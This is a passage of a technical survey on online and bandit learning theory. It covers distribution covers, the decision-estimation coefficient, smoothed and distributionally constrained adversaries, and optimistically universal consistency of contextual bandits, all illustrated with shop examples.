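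If the actions are countable, single actions are enough. Suppose p gives the actions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and for every function in the hull, a draw from p is near-best with probability at least 0.01. All actions after the seventh have a combined probability of 1/128, which is less than 0.01, so every function has a near-best action among the first seven. The shop can use these seven actions against any opponent, because the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the list.

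For uncountable sets, such as all shades, the class of functions that equal 1 almost everywhere has no finite list of this kind, since some function in it is 0 on the whole list. Hanneke and Wang show that a positive volume for the hull still guarantees a finite distribution cover. They choose p so that, for every function in the hull, a draw from p is near-best to accuracy αβ/8 with probability at least δ. They then suppose, for contradiction, that no finite cover exists. In that case they can choose functions g₁, …, g_m from the hull one at a time so that, given any record of a draw on the earlier functions, the draw is α-near-best for the next with probability at most 1 − β. This is possible because there are finitely many possible records, each defines a distribution over actions, and these distributions are not a cover. As m grows, draws that are α-near-best for almost all of any sizeable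 group of these functions become exponentially rare.

For each function, a draw from p is near-best at the fine accuracy with probability at least δ, so some action is near-best at that accuracy for at least δm of the functions. Let h be the average of those functions. Since that action is almost optimal for each of them, another action can be near-best for h at the fine accuracy only if it is α-near-best for all but a fraction β/4 of them. Such actions are exponentially rare, and for large m a draw from p is one of them with probability below δ. Since h is in the hull, this contradicts the choice of p.

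The proof requires h to belong to the class, and the statement is false for classes that do not contain their own averages. Hanneke and Wang give the example of tastes that equal 1 on a third of all shades, 0 on another third and 1/2 on the rest. A shade drawn uniformly at random is best with probability 1/3, but no finite distribution cover exists. A stationary learner does not need a cover because a shade that works for one customer also works for later ones.

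If a class is learnable against oblivious opponents, the hull has positive volume. It therefore has finite distribution covers, which give an algorithm that works against adaptive opponents. So the same classes are learnable against both kinds of opponent, as long as regret is the ordinary kind. This result doesn't cover how fast a class can be learned, and the bounds on speed are very different. Suppose the volume of the hull is 0.1 at every accuracy the proofs require. The oblivious method needs a list of about 70 actions. For adaptive opponents, Hanneke and Wang bound the size of the cover by exp(8 ln(2/v)/(βv)), where v is the volume at accuracy αβ/8. For v = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁰⁴¹ distributions, so the regret bound would be useful only for runs longer than that.

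### An earlier measure: loss against information

Foster and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the convex hull governs adversarial learning. Their measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), compares what an action may lose with what it would reveal. A model M gives each action a distribution of rewards. Let M̄ be a reference model, which stands for the learner's current guess. The coefficient is

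dec(λ) = sup over M̄ of inf over p of sup over M of E[loss of a under M − λD²(M(a), M̄(a))],

where a is drawn from p, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical reward distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose its odds so that a large expected loss comes with evidence that the current guess is wrong.

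Mixing can keep this coefficient above zero, as in the example of customers who like half of all shades. When all customers share one taste, M̄ is a taste from the class, and the shop shows a shade that M̄ includes. If the true taste also includes it, the shop loses nothing. Otherwise the shop loses 1 but sees a failure where M̄ predicted a certain sale. The distance is then 2 and the bracket is 1 − 2λ, so the coefficient is zero once λ reaches 1/2. In the convex hull, M̄ can give every shade a 1/2 probability of selling, while the true model has a secret shade that p never draws. The shop then loses 1/2, but every sale or failure is just as M̄ predicts, so the coefficient is at least 1/2 for every λ.

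For finitely many actions, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

dec(λ)·T + λ ln(K/δ)

for the best choice of λ, with the coefficient computed on the convex hull. This bound holds against adaptive opponents. The matching lower bound uses only oblivious ones and applies to algorithms whose regret is rarely far above its typical size. For K separate actions, the coefficient is of order K/λ, which gives regret of order √(KT ln K), much like Exp3.

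The DEC covers more kinds of feedback than the maximin volume. For example, it applies to the multi-page visits in the previous section, where the shop also sees which page a customer opens next. If every visitor follows the same dynamics, the DEC grows only polynomially with the number of products A, kinds of page S and pages per visit H. The average of two sets of dynamics is usually not itself a set of dynamics on the same states, because early pages can reveal which set a visitor follows. The DEC can therefore grow as A^min(S, H) once these averages are included, which explains why learning is exponentially hard when the dynamics change freely.

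The DEC's characterisation of learnability is narrower, though, with two restrictions that the volume criterion lacks. It assumes finitely many actions, or a number that may grow with T but whose logarithm grows more slowly than T. It also requires regret of order T^c with c below 1, so it doesn't cover a class whose best regret is, say, T/log T.

### Without noise, the question can be undecidable

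The coin-tossing argument relies on noise, because a reward that is only a sale or a failure carries at most one bit of information. An exact reward can carry far more. Suppose the shop has products numbered 1, 2, 3, …, where product k always earns 1 and every other product earns exactly 1/(k + 2). If the shop sees these rewards without noise, a single trial of any product reveals k, so the shop can offer the best product to its second customer. If these values are instead the probabilities that each product sells, the shop sees only sales and failures, and no fixed number of trials is enough for every k. The volume of this class is zero at every α below 1/2, so for this class the criterion is correct only when the rewards are noisy.

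Hanneke and Yang prove that no criterion can determine learnability in every noise-free case. They construct a class of reward functions on the real numbers for which ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute that a learning algorithm exists, assuming ZFC is consistent. The class is learnable under some additional axioms and unlearnable under others. The result applies both to finding a near-best action and to achieving sublinear regret, since the paper proves that the two are equivalent for stationary noise-free rewards.

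The proof starts from EMX, a problem already known to be undecidable. In EMX, a learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution P and must choose a set from a given family whose probability under P is nearly the highest possible. Hanneke and Yang turn this into a bandit problem with two groups of actions. Each action in the first group stands for a set in the family, and its reward increases with the set's probability under P. The second group supplies the samples, because the learner can pick one of its actions at random and convert the exact reward into a sample from P. A bandit learner can therefore do whatever an EMX learner can.

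The other direction is harder because a bandit learner might get extra information from the exact rewards. The construction prevents this in the second group by assigning many reward functions to each P, so the rewards a learner sees look like ordinary random samples. The rewards in the first group must stay exact, and most of the technical work is showing that a bandit learner's choices still yield an EMX learner without those values.

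Hanneke and Yang conclude that a criterion for learnability in noise-free bandits probably cannot be complete, explicit and simple all at once. Classification has such a criterion, because a well-behaved class of yes-or-no rules is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension, a single number, is finite. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) identify a related limit on using any such dimension to describe which bandit classes are learnable.

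Some restricted families still have simple criteria. For noise-free rewards of 0 or 1, Hanneke and Yang prove that a class is learnable exactly when its original maximin volume is positive. This criterion holds only for learners that randomise. If the reward is 1 on all but finitely many shades, one random draw succeeds with probability 1. A deterministic learner tries shades in a fixed order until one succeeds, and for any number of trials, some function in the class is 0 on every shade tried. UCB-type methods are deterministic, so they cannot learn this class even though the reward function never changes.

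### Two open questions about speed

Hanneke and Wang leave two questions open, and neither appears to have an answer as of early December 2026.

One open question is how large a distribution cover has to be for a given volume. If N distributions form a cover, the shop can pick one at random and draw an action from it. This gives a near-best action with probability at least (1 − β)/N for every function in the hull, so N has a lower bound of (1 − β) divided by the volume. For a volume of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the smallest cover has at least 9 distributions, and the proved upper bound is about 10¹⁰⁴¹. A much smaller upper bound would also bring the guarantee against adaptive opponents closer to the one against oblivious opponents.

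The other question, raised by Hanneke and Wang, is whether every possible rate of regret, including rates only just below T, is optimal for some reward class. The optimal regret grows as √T for two separate products and at most about as fast as T^(2/3) for smooth tastes.

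## Random situations with adversarial answers

In problems with contexts, an opponent may control the contexts, the rewards or both. In classification with full information, the learner sees a point x in each round, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. Regret is the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best function in a known class F of functions that assign a label to every point. For many such classes, an opponent who controls only the labels does little harm, but one who also controls the points makes learning impossible.

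### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the shop sees each customer's income x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts whether she will buy an expensive lamp. F consists of *thresholds*. For each number θ, it contains the function that predicts a purchase exactly when x ≥ θ.

First, suppose that customers buy exactly when their income reaches a fixed threshold, and that incomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. The shop predicts a purchase only if the customer earns at least as much as some earlier buyer, so it makes a mistake only when the new customer is a buyer who earns less than all previous buyers. By symmetry, the newest of t + 1 customers is the lowest-earning buyer with probability at most 1/(t + 1). Over a million customers, the shop therefore makes fewer than 15 mistakes on average.

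Suppose an opponent chooses the incomes. The first customer has an income of 0.5, and a coin toss decides whether she buys. If she does, the next income is 0.25, and otherwise it is 0.75. Each later income is the midpoint between the highest income of a non-buyer and the lowest income of a buyer, and a new coin toss decides whether that customer buys. Every prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, so the shop makes 500,000 mistakes on average over a million customers, while any threshold inside the final gap makes none. The opponent can toss all the coins before the first customer arrives, so it doesn't need to see the shop's predictions.

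The *VC dimension* of F is the largest number of points on which the functions in F produce every possible pattern of labels. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the lower of two incomes 1 and the higher one 0. The *Littlestone dimension*, which appeared earlier as a count of mistakes, allows each point to depend on the labels before it. It is the depth of the deepest binary tree of points such that, for every path down the tree, some function in F fits all the labels. For thresholds it is infinite, because the opponent can keep halving the gap forever. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, recall the classical regret bounds, which are of order √(dT) for independent points and VC dimension d, and √(LT) for arbitrary points and Littlestone dimension L.

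### Random points and adversarial labels

Lazaric and Munos (2009), in *Hybrid Stochastic-Adversarial On-line Learning*, studied a setting in which the points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, and an opponent chooses the labels. The opponent may react to the current point and to all earlier points and predictions. In their example, a company predicts who will buy a new phone. The distribution of its customers' ages and salaries stays roughly the same, but preferences can change quickly when a competitor releases a product.

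Finite VC dimension is enough in this case. To see why, suppose first that the shop knew all n incomes in advance. A million different incomes divide the thresholds into 1,000,001 groups, and all thresholds in a group make the same predictions for these customers. The shop therefore needs only one threshold from each group. For a class of VC dimension d, there are at most (en/d)^d groups. Exponential weighting over one function per group has regret of at most

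√(2nd ln(en/d)) + √((n/2) ln(1/β))

with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the labels are. For thresholds and a million customers, this is about 7,000 mistakes at the 99% level.

The shop does not know future incomes, but past ones can take their place. Lazaric and Munos's algorithm works in epochs.

1. At the start of an epoch, it groups the functions by their predictions on all the points so far and keeps one function from each group.
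2. It runs a fresh copy of exponential weighting on these functions until the number of points has doubled.

A discarded function agrees with its group's representative on every past point. In a class of finite VC dimension, how often two functions disagree on past points is a good estimate of how often they will disagree on new points from the same distribution, simultaneously for all pairs of functions. The representative therefore seldom disagrees with the discarded function during the next epoch. This argument holds for any labels, because two functions can differ in mistakes only where their predictions differ. If the opponent chose the points, it could show one income for a whole epoch, leaving only two thresholds, and then switch to incomes where those two did badly.

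The total regret is of order √(nd log n), but the constants in the theorem are large. For thresholds and a million customers, the theorem allows about 262,000 mistakes at the 99% level.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari show in *Online Learning* (2011) that the choice of points governs the difficulty of such problems, however the opponent chooses the labels. If coin tosses decide all the labels, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, and its regret depends on how well the best function in F happens to match the tosses. For thresholds and a million random incomes, the best function gets about 800 more labels right than expected by chance. On the incomes that halve the gap, it gets 500,000 more right. Rakhlin and his co-authors prove that, for a learner who knows the distribution of the points, any other way of choosing labels is worse by at most a constant factor for random points and a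 logarithmic factor for arbitrary points.

Recent work has improved the hybrid guarantee. Wu and Szpankowski (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features*, construct a finite list of prediction rules that see the points one at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F matches some rule on the list at all T points. The logarithm of the list's length is at most

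7d(1 + ln T) + ln(1/δ) + ln 3,

where earlier lists for general classes needed order d log² T. Exponential weighting over this list reduces the 262,000 mistakes to about 16,500. The guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the whole sequence of points before it chooses the first label, so in the terminology of the reward models the labels may be prescient.

The improvement comes from how the construction divides the rules between labels. When functions that fit the labels so far could still give a new point either label, earlier constructions assigned half of the remaining rules to each. Wu and Szpankowski assign more rules to the label that leaves the functions more freedom at other points. For example, take the class that contains the function 0 and every function that equals 1 at a single point. As long as all labels have been 0, both labels remain possible at each new point. Equal splits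 would leave a 2^(−T) share of the rules for the sequence of T zeros, but the unequal splits leave 6/((T + 2)(T + 3)).

The list still has length T^(O(d)), too long to search when d is large. Other methods avoid such lists by calling a routine that finds the best function in F for a given set of labelled points. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this type had regret of order √d · T^(3/4), up to logarithms. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) lowers this to order √(dT), again up to logarithms. It also applies its method to contextual bandit problems with finitely many policies, where the regret is of order T^(2/3).

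### Smoothed opponents

The threshold opponent must place points with extreme precision. After a million halvings, its incomes have a million binary digits. A *smoothed* opponent cannot be this precise. In each round, it must choose a distribution for the next point that gives no region more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed *base measure* gives it. If σ is 1, every point follows the base measure and the points are independent. As σ approaches 0, the opponent approaches full control. With a uniform base measure and σ = 0.01, it must spread each income over a total length of at least 0.01.

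Suppose the shop knows that the base is uniform and that one threshold labels every customer correctly. The shop tracks the gap that must contain this threshold. For each income inside the gap, it predicts the label that most thresholds in the gap would give, so each mistake at least halves the gap. Once the gap is shorter than σ/T, the next income falls inside it with probability below 1/T, so the shop expects at most one more mistake. With σ = 0.01 and a million customers, 27 mistakes shrink the gap far enough, compared with 20 for independent incomes, so letting the opponent concentrate incomes a hundred times more adds only seven mistakes to the bound.

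*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) reports that regret usually depends on σ only through log(1/σ) when the learner knows the base measure. Its algorithm, R-Cover, requires neither the base measure nor σ and has regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, for arbitrary labels. This expression interpolates between the two extremes. For d = 1 and a million rounds, it is 1,000 at σ = 1, 10,000 at σ = 0.01, and a million at σ = 0.000001, which guarantees nothing because it equals the number of rounds.

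An algorithm that doesn't know the base measure can't do much better. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which an opponent can force any such algorithm to make at least the smaller of √(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12 and T/24 mistakes, even when one function in the class is always right. The opponent can keep moving to regions the learner had no reason to prepare for, and it can do so more often when σ is smaller.

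Rakhlin and his co-authors used smoothing to show that some impossibility results fail under small changes to their assumptions. Half-spaces, which label points by the side of a plane they fall on, have infinite Littlestone dimension, but they become learnable if even exponentially small noise disturbs every point the opponent chooses.

### Opponents restricted to a set of laws

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, replace the smoothness condition with an arbitrary set U of permitted distributions. In each round, the opponent chooses a distribution from U, and the next point is drawn from it. If U contains only one distribution, the points are independent, and if it contains every distribution, the opponent controls them fully. They study which combinations of F and U are learnable.

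The answer can depend on when the opponent chooses. Here an *oblivious* opponent fixes the laws and labelling rules for all rounds before any point appears. This definition restricts the opponent more than the oblivious reward model does, because rewards in that model may depend on past contexts. An *adaptive* opponent chooses each law after seeing the earlier points, labels and predictions.

Against either kind of opponent, thresholds are learnable exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a finite limit on how many disjoint intervals can each receive probability at least ε from some law in U. If U contains the uniform laws on all intervals of length 0.01, at most 200 disjoint intervals can have probability at least 1/2, since each must have length at least 0.005. If the opponent can place points exactly, there is no limit, and the opponent can search through the intervals by halving as before.

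For other classes, the conditions for the two opponents differ. For a class F of finite VC dimension, Blanchard and Kpotufe's condition for oblivious opponents has an equivalent form in terms of trees. Each node has a law from U, or a mixture of such laws, and two functions from F that disagree with probability at least ε under that law. Each of the two functions has its own branch leading down from the node. Every function further down a branch must agree with that branch's function except with probability at most ε/3 under the node's law. F is learnable against an oblivious opponent exactly when, for every ε, the depth of these trees is bounded.

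Deep trees prevent learning because the opponent can choose a path by tossing coins before the game. In each round, it draws a point from the distribution at the next node on the path and labels it with the function on the chosen branch. Where the node's two functions disagree, the label is a coin toss, so the learner makes at least εT/2 mistakes on average. The function at the end of the path makes at most εT/3, so the regret is at least εT/6.

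An adaptive opponent can also use the exact positions of earlier points. For a fixed ε, each nonempty set of functions has level at least 0. A set V has level at least k + 1 if some law in U gives probability at least ε to the points x for which the functions in V that label x as 0 and those that label x as 1 each form a set of level at least k. F is learnable against adaptive opponents exactly when its level is finite for every ε. If the opponent can place points exactly, this level is the Littlestone dimension.

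If the level k is finite, the learner can predict the label whose functions have the higher level. After a mistake, it keeps only the functions with the correct label if that lowers the level. Otherwise, the point was in a region with probability below ε. If some function in F is always right, the learner therefore makes at most k + εT mistakes in expectation. For arbitrary labels, it can run exponential weighting over many copies of this rule, each of which makes its corrections in a different set of at most k rounds. If the levels are unbounded, the opponent can label every point by a coin toss and continue with the functions that fit, which causes regret of at least εT/2.

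### A class where watching the draws matters

The two conditions can differ even for a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose the shop gets its customers by invitation, and each customer's code is her inviter's code followed by a new random number between 0 and 1. The opponent chooses who invites the next customer but does not control the random number. For every code c, F contains the function that predicts purchases by only the customer with code c and the people in the chain of invitations that led to her.

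This class has VC dimension 1. If one of two customers is on the chain that led to the other, no function marks the later customer without the earlier one. If neither is on the other's chain, no function marks both.

An oblivious opponent must choose the inviters' codes for all rounds in advance. With probability 1, the random number in a new customer's code then matches none of these codes, so no customer who appears in the game invites another. Each function in F therefore marks at most one of the customers who appear. A shop that never predicts a purchase has regret of at most 1, however the opponent chooses the labels.

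An adaptive opponent tosses a coin to decide whether each customer buys. A customer who buys invites the next one. If she doesn't buy, the person who invited her invites the next one instead. The buyers form a single chain, and the function for the last buyer's code is right in every round. Each of the shop's predictions is wrong with probability 1/2, so its expected regret after a million customers is 500,000.

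This opponent ignores the shop's predictions and needs to see only the random numbers, which an oblivious opponent cannot know in advance. *Online Learning* proves more generally that, under mild technical conditions, an opponent that reacts only to its own past moves can cause as much ordinary regret as one that also watches the learner. By contrast, a bandit reward class is learnable against oblivious opponents exactly when it is learnable against adaptive ones.

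### Why linear classifiers behave like thresholds

For linear classifiers, which include half-spaces, Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that the two conditions coincide. In the plane, this is because if an adaptive opponent can force linear regret, it can do so using only classifiers whose boundaries are arbitrarily close to some limiting line. Their predictions differ only near that line, so laws in U must give probability at least ε to arbitrarily narrow strips around it.

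If this probability lies beside the line, the opponent can find a sequence of separate strips, each closer to the line than the last. Slightly shifted or tilted lines separate these strips in order, just as thresholds separate intervals. The opponent can plan a search through the strips before the game because it doesn't matter where in a strip a point lands, whereas in the invitation example the next step depends on the exact number drawn. If the probability lies on the limiting line, the classifiers act as thresholds along that line, and the argument for thresholds applies. In higher dimensions, the same reasoning reduces the problem by one dimension at a time.

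Blanchard and Kpotufe also show that a learner of linear classifiers does not need to know U, because one algorithm succeeds against every set of laws for which learning is possible.

### All VC classes at once

Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin later asked which sets of laws make *every* class of finite VC dimension learnable. They prove that a set U does so exactly when it is *generalised smooth*. This means that there are a base measure μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(m) tending to 0 as m does, such that

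μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A))

for every law μ in U and every region A. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(m) = m/σ. With ρ(m) = √m, a region of base probability 0.0001 may receive probability 0.01, and the permitted ratio keeps growing as regions shrink, so no fixed σ describes this set.

If U is not generalised smooth, there are infinitely many separate regions that each have probability at least some fixed ε under some law in U. The proof labels these regions with rational numbers and uses thresholds on the labels, so the opponent can search through the regions as it searched through incomes. The set of laws in the invitation example is not generalised smooth, because the customers invited by different people form separate regions.

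To test whether every VC class is learnable, it is therefore enough to check thresholds under every ordering of the points. If the average number of mistakes tends to zero for all of them, then every VC class has a regret bound that depends only on U and the VC dimension. This holds even if the average tends to zero at no fixed rate, and only when some threshold is always right. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin's algorithms achieve such bounds without knowing U.

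Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin's theorem does not decide whether a particular class is learnable, because a set of laws can be too rich for some VC classes and still permit others. For instance, any class of finite Littlestone dimension is learnable even if U contains every law. Blanchard and Kpotufe's conditions cover individual classes when the learner knows U. When it doesn't, there appears to be no known general criterion for which classes, like linear classifiers, allow one algorithm to succeed against every learnable set of laws. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin leave extending their theorem to more than two labels and to numerical predictions for future work. Numerical predictions may behave differently, since Wu and Szpankowski found that their shorter lists have no general counterpart there. One family of S-shaped curves has complexity 1 by the usual analogue of VC dimension, but for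 predictions accurate to within 1/T, the logarithm of the list's length must grow at least as fast as log² T.

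## Learning any policy: where changing rewards break a universal method

A learner compared with thresholds, or with another class of finite VC dimension, only has to match the best policy in that class. If only customers with middle incomes buy the lamp, no threshold predicts sales well, so a shop can match the best threshold and still miss most of the sales it could have made. A more ambitious benchmark includes every measurable policy. A shop can often match this benchmark even under bandit feedback, depending on how the contexts arise and whether the rewards can change.

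### Universal consistency

A learning rule is *consistent* if, for every measurable policy π, with probability one,

limsup (1/T) Σ (rₜ(π(Xₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The limsup is the highest level that the average keeps coming back to as T grows. The average regret must therefore be close to zero, or negative, at *every* sufficiently late round. A rule that falls behind for a while and then catches up, again and again, is not consistent if it falls behind by 5% each time. A rule is *universally consistent* under a context process if it is consistent for every reward mechanism in the model.

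This requirement does not limit how long learning can take. In the earlier example, where only one of infinitely many products sells, no algorithm has sublinear worst-case regret. But if that product sells to everybody, a shop that tries the products in order eventually finds it, and its average regret then tends to zero.

Universal consistency is impossible under some context processes, so any guarantee has to assume that it is possible under the given process. Researchers call this the optimist's assumption, because a learner usually cannot check it from data. It requires only that some rule be universally consistent under that process, and the rule may be designed specifically for it. An *optimistically universal* rule is a single rule that is universally consistent under every process that satisfies the assumption.

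### Two classes of context process

Two conditions on the contexts, called C1 and C2, recur throughout this theory. Blanchard and colleagues define them as follows.

- **C2.** For every sequence of disjoint sets of contexts A₁, A₂, …, the number of these sets that the process visits in the first T rounds, divided by T, tends to zero with probability one.
- **C1.** Let μ(A) be the limsup of the share of the first T rounds in which the context lies in A. For every shrinking sequence A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with no context common to all the sets, the expected value of μ(Aₖ) tends to zero.

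A process in C2 does not keep moving to completely new territory. A process in C1 must also meet this condition, and it must not keep spending a fixed share of its time in ever smaller sets.

| Customers | In C1? | In C2? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes drawn independently from one distribution | yes | yes |
| Customer 1 comes once, customer 2 twice in a row, customer 3 three times, and so on | no | yes |
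| Customers 1, 2, 3, … come once each | no | no |

Independent incomes satisfy C1 even though they may never repeat exactly. For instance, the share of customers with incomes below 1/k approaches the probability of such an income, which shrinks to zero as k grows. In the second row, the process is in C2 because only about 1,400 different customers appear in the first million rounds. But C1 fails because, for every k, customers numbered k and above eventually make up nearly all visits. In the third row, no rule is universally consistent, as in the earlier example where no customer resembles another.

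The two classes differ only because contexts can repeat. For any fixed M, if we keep only each context's first M appearances in a C2 process, the kept rounds satisfy C1.

### One rule for stationary rewards

Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) settled the case of stationary rewards in *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*. With finitely many actions, a universally consistent rule exists exactly when the context process is in C2, and a single optimistically universal rule works for every process in C2. C2 is also the exact condition for learning with full information, so seeing only the reward of the chosen action does not make fewer processes learnable.

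Their rule combines two strategies. *Personalisation* runs a separate bandit algorithm for each context, so the shop learns customer 500's taste only from customer 500. This works well when contexts repeat often. *Generalisation* pools data from all contexts to find a policy that does well overall.

To generalise, the shop needs a list of policies, because it cannot compare itself with uncountably many. For incomes, the list could contain every policy that divides the scale at finitely many rational numbers and recommends one product on each piece. Under any C1 process, every measurable policy agrees with some policy on such a list in all but an arbitrarily small share of rounds. The EXPINF algorithm competes with the first few policies on the list and gradually adds more. After T rounds, it competes with the first T^(1/8) policies, which is only five after a million rounds and 100 after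 10¹⁶. Its regret against them is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms.

The combined rule generalises until a context has appeared M times in the recent past, and then personalises. Since the right M depends on the process, the rule sets aside some rounds to estimate how well each strategy does, and raises M when the estimates are better for a larger value. These estimates are useful because, with stationary rewards, a strategy's performance on a context does not change between the estimate and the decision.

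### Where the choice between strategies fails

Personalisation and generalisation each work against adaptive rewards when used alone. Suppose customer k comes k times in a row, and the shop runs Exp3 separately for each customer, tuned to her number of visits. With two products, Exp3's regret bound for customer k is 1.665√k. Over the first million rounds, these bounds add up to about 59,000 sales, or 5.9% of the rounds, and the percentage keeps falling. Blanchard and colleagues prove that personalisation is universally consistent whenever the number of distinct contexts grows more slowly than T. They use Exp3-IX, whose guarantee holds with high probability even against an opponent who sees the learner's past choices. EXPINF also uses Exp3-IX, so generalisation still works for every C1 process.

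Choosing between the strategies is difficult because customers might respond according to income while the shop is testing them, which makes generalisation look good, and then according to individual taste once the shop has chosen to generalise. The following theorem applies to every possible rule, including those that test at random times.

Suppose there are finitely many actions, at least two, and the context space admits a *non-atomic* probability measure, one that gives each point probability zero, such as the uniform distribution on incomes. Then no optimistically universal rule exists for memoryless rewards or for any of the more powerful models. In particular, there is a rule that is universally consistent under all C1 processes and another that is universally consistent under all deterministic C2 processes, but no single rule is universally consistent under both classes.

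### A safe kettle and an uncertain lamp

The proof assumes that an arbitrary rule is optimistically universal, then builds a list of customers on which that rule fails and another rule succeeds.

Suppose the kettle earns 0.75 from every customer, while the lamp earns either 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin toss for each customer. Trying the lamp on a new customer therefore earns 0.5 on average, 0.25 less than the kettle. But if she comes back, the shop knows which product is better for her.

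Customers arrive in busy periods. In one period, 250,000 new customers come between rounds 1,000,000 and 1,250,000, then return three more times in the same order until the period ends at round 2,000,000. Nothing sells until the next busy period, which is much longer and brings new customers with new tosses. The customers are independent draws from a non-atomic distribution, and as long as each comes four times, the process is in C1.

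Consider a shop that shows the lamp to every customer on her first visit and the better product afterwards.

| Part of the period | Gain over always showing the kettle | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First visits | −62,500 | −62,500 |
| Second visits | +31,250 | −31,250 |
| Third visits | +31,250 | 0 |
| Fourth visits | +31,250 | +31,250 |

By the end of the period, the experiment has gained the shop more than it lost. But at round 1,250,000 the shop is 62,500 behind, or 0.05 per round. If it experiments the same way in every period, its average regret keeps returning to about that level, so the shop is not consistent. Consistency is achievable because the process is in C1, so an optimistically universal rule must achieve it. To do so, the rule must try the lamp on a shrinking share of new customers as the periods go by.

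The method cannot simply postpone its experiments to the second or third visit, because they lose just as much reward then. Gains from earlier experiments can offset the losses from a few new ones, so the proof lets the bound on new experiments grow fourfold with each round of visits. If the opponent waits for a late enough period, even these growing bounds are small. On average, at least half of the visits in that period then come from customers who have never seen the lamp.

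On each of these visits, the lamp would have earned 0.25 more than the kettle with probability 1/2. The shop therefore loses at least 500,000 × 0.125 = 62,500 by round 2,000,000, or 1/32 per round, compared with the better product for each customer.

This loss is not yet regret against a policy, because no policy chosen in advance could match future coin tosses. But since the average loss over all possible customers and tosses is at least 1/32 per round, some particular list of customers and tosses causes at least that loss. The opponent fixes this list. Assigning each listed customer her better product is then an ordinary policy, and the shop's regret against it is at least 1/32 per round.

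The opponent then starts a new stage in which every customer comes eight times. It waits until the rule has again nearly stopped experimenting, fixes the list, and moves on to 16 visits, 32 visits and so on. It can plan all this before the first customer arrives because it needs only a description of the rule, not its actual choices.

The finished list is deterministic. The number of visits per customer keeps doubling, so the number of different customers grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and personalisation would succeed. But the rule under study has average regret of at least 1/32 at the end of every stage, so it is not optimistically universal.

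On the finished list, each customer responds the same way at every visit, so a single fixed law fits all the rewards. The rule fails because it also had to work in another possible future, in which no customer came more than four times and each period brought new tosses. That future is impossible under stationary rewards, where the lamp's reward would be one fixed function of the context. A shop that generalised would then learn this function increasingly well instead of giving up on the lamp.

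### A process that no rule can learn

A rule might still be designed for each process separately. For some C2 processes, even this is not enough when rewards can change.

Blanchard and colleagues construct one from separate regions of the context space, pictured here as towns. The towns take turns being busy. Town 1 gets every second period, town 2 every fourth, town 3 every eighth and so on, so each town is busy infinitely often. Each period is as long as all the time before it. Every period brings new customers. Within a period, each customer comes once in town 1, twice in towns 2 and 3, four times in towns 4 to 7, and so on.

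This process is in C2. Within each town, customers are independent draws from one distribution, apart from repeats, so they reach new sets less and less often. In high-numbered towns, each customer comes so many times that new customers are rare.

The shop can know all of this and still fail under memoryless rewards. In town 1, the lamp's tosses might change at every return, so a consistent rule has to cut back its experiments there. Once it does, the opponent fixes the tosses in town 1 permanently and repeats the process in a town the shop has not yet visited. The shop's average regret is at least 1/128 at infinitely many rounds.

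For finitely many actions and a context space with a non-atomic probability measure, the theorems sharpen the earlier chain of learnable classes to

C1 ⊊ C(adaptive) ⊆ C(oblivious) ⊆ C(memoryless) ⊊ C2,

where ⊊ means that the larger class contains at least one more process. The loss is real but limited, because C1 already includes all independent draws from one distribution and all stationary processes.

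### C5 and the schedule for counting repeats

Blanchard and colleagues found the exact condition for adaptive rewards and called it C5. A C2 process always satisfies C1 if we ignore all repeats, but it may not if we count them all. C5 requires that there is some schedule on which we can count more and more of the repeats and still satisfy C1.

To define the schedule, divide the rounds into stretches that double in length, from 2ᵘ to 2ᵘ⁺¹. At scale i, divide each stretch into 2ⁱ equal parts, and let S(i) contain every round whose context has not yet appeared in the same part. A customer who comes all the time is counted once per stretch at scale 0 and eight times at scale 3. A process is in C5 if there are switching times T₀ < T₁ < T₂ < … such that the contexts in the rounds

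S = ⋃ᵢ (S(i) ∩ {t ≥ Tᵢ})

satisfy C1. The shares in C1 are still shares of all T rounds, not only of the counted ones.

If customer k comes k times in a row, the process is in C5. With a slow enough schedule, each part is much longer than any customer's run of visits, so the schedule counts most customers only once. The process with the towns is not in C5. On any schedule, the scale eventually becomes fine enough to count every visit to town 10. From then on, town 10 accounts for about half of all rounds at the end of each of its busy periods. The same happens for every other town, so however large k is, the towns numbered k and above still account for at least about half of all rounds at the ends of their busy periods.

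**C5 is enough.** The rule for C5 processes takes the switching times as input. It sorts rounds into categories by how often the current context has appeared in the same part of the stretch (1 to 3 times, 4 to 15, 16 to 63, and so on). For each category, it runs exponential weighting over personalisation and the first i policies on the list, where i is the current scale.

In the category with 4ᵖ or more appearances, personalisation loses an average of order 2⁻ᵖ per round, which is small for large p. For small p, the category contains at most a fixed multiple of the counted rounds, so it satisfies C1 and some policy on the list does well. The rule assigns customers to strategies at random throughout instead of using separate test rounds, so an opponent cannot treat tests differently from ordinary sales.

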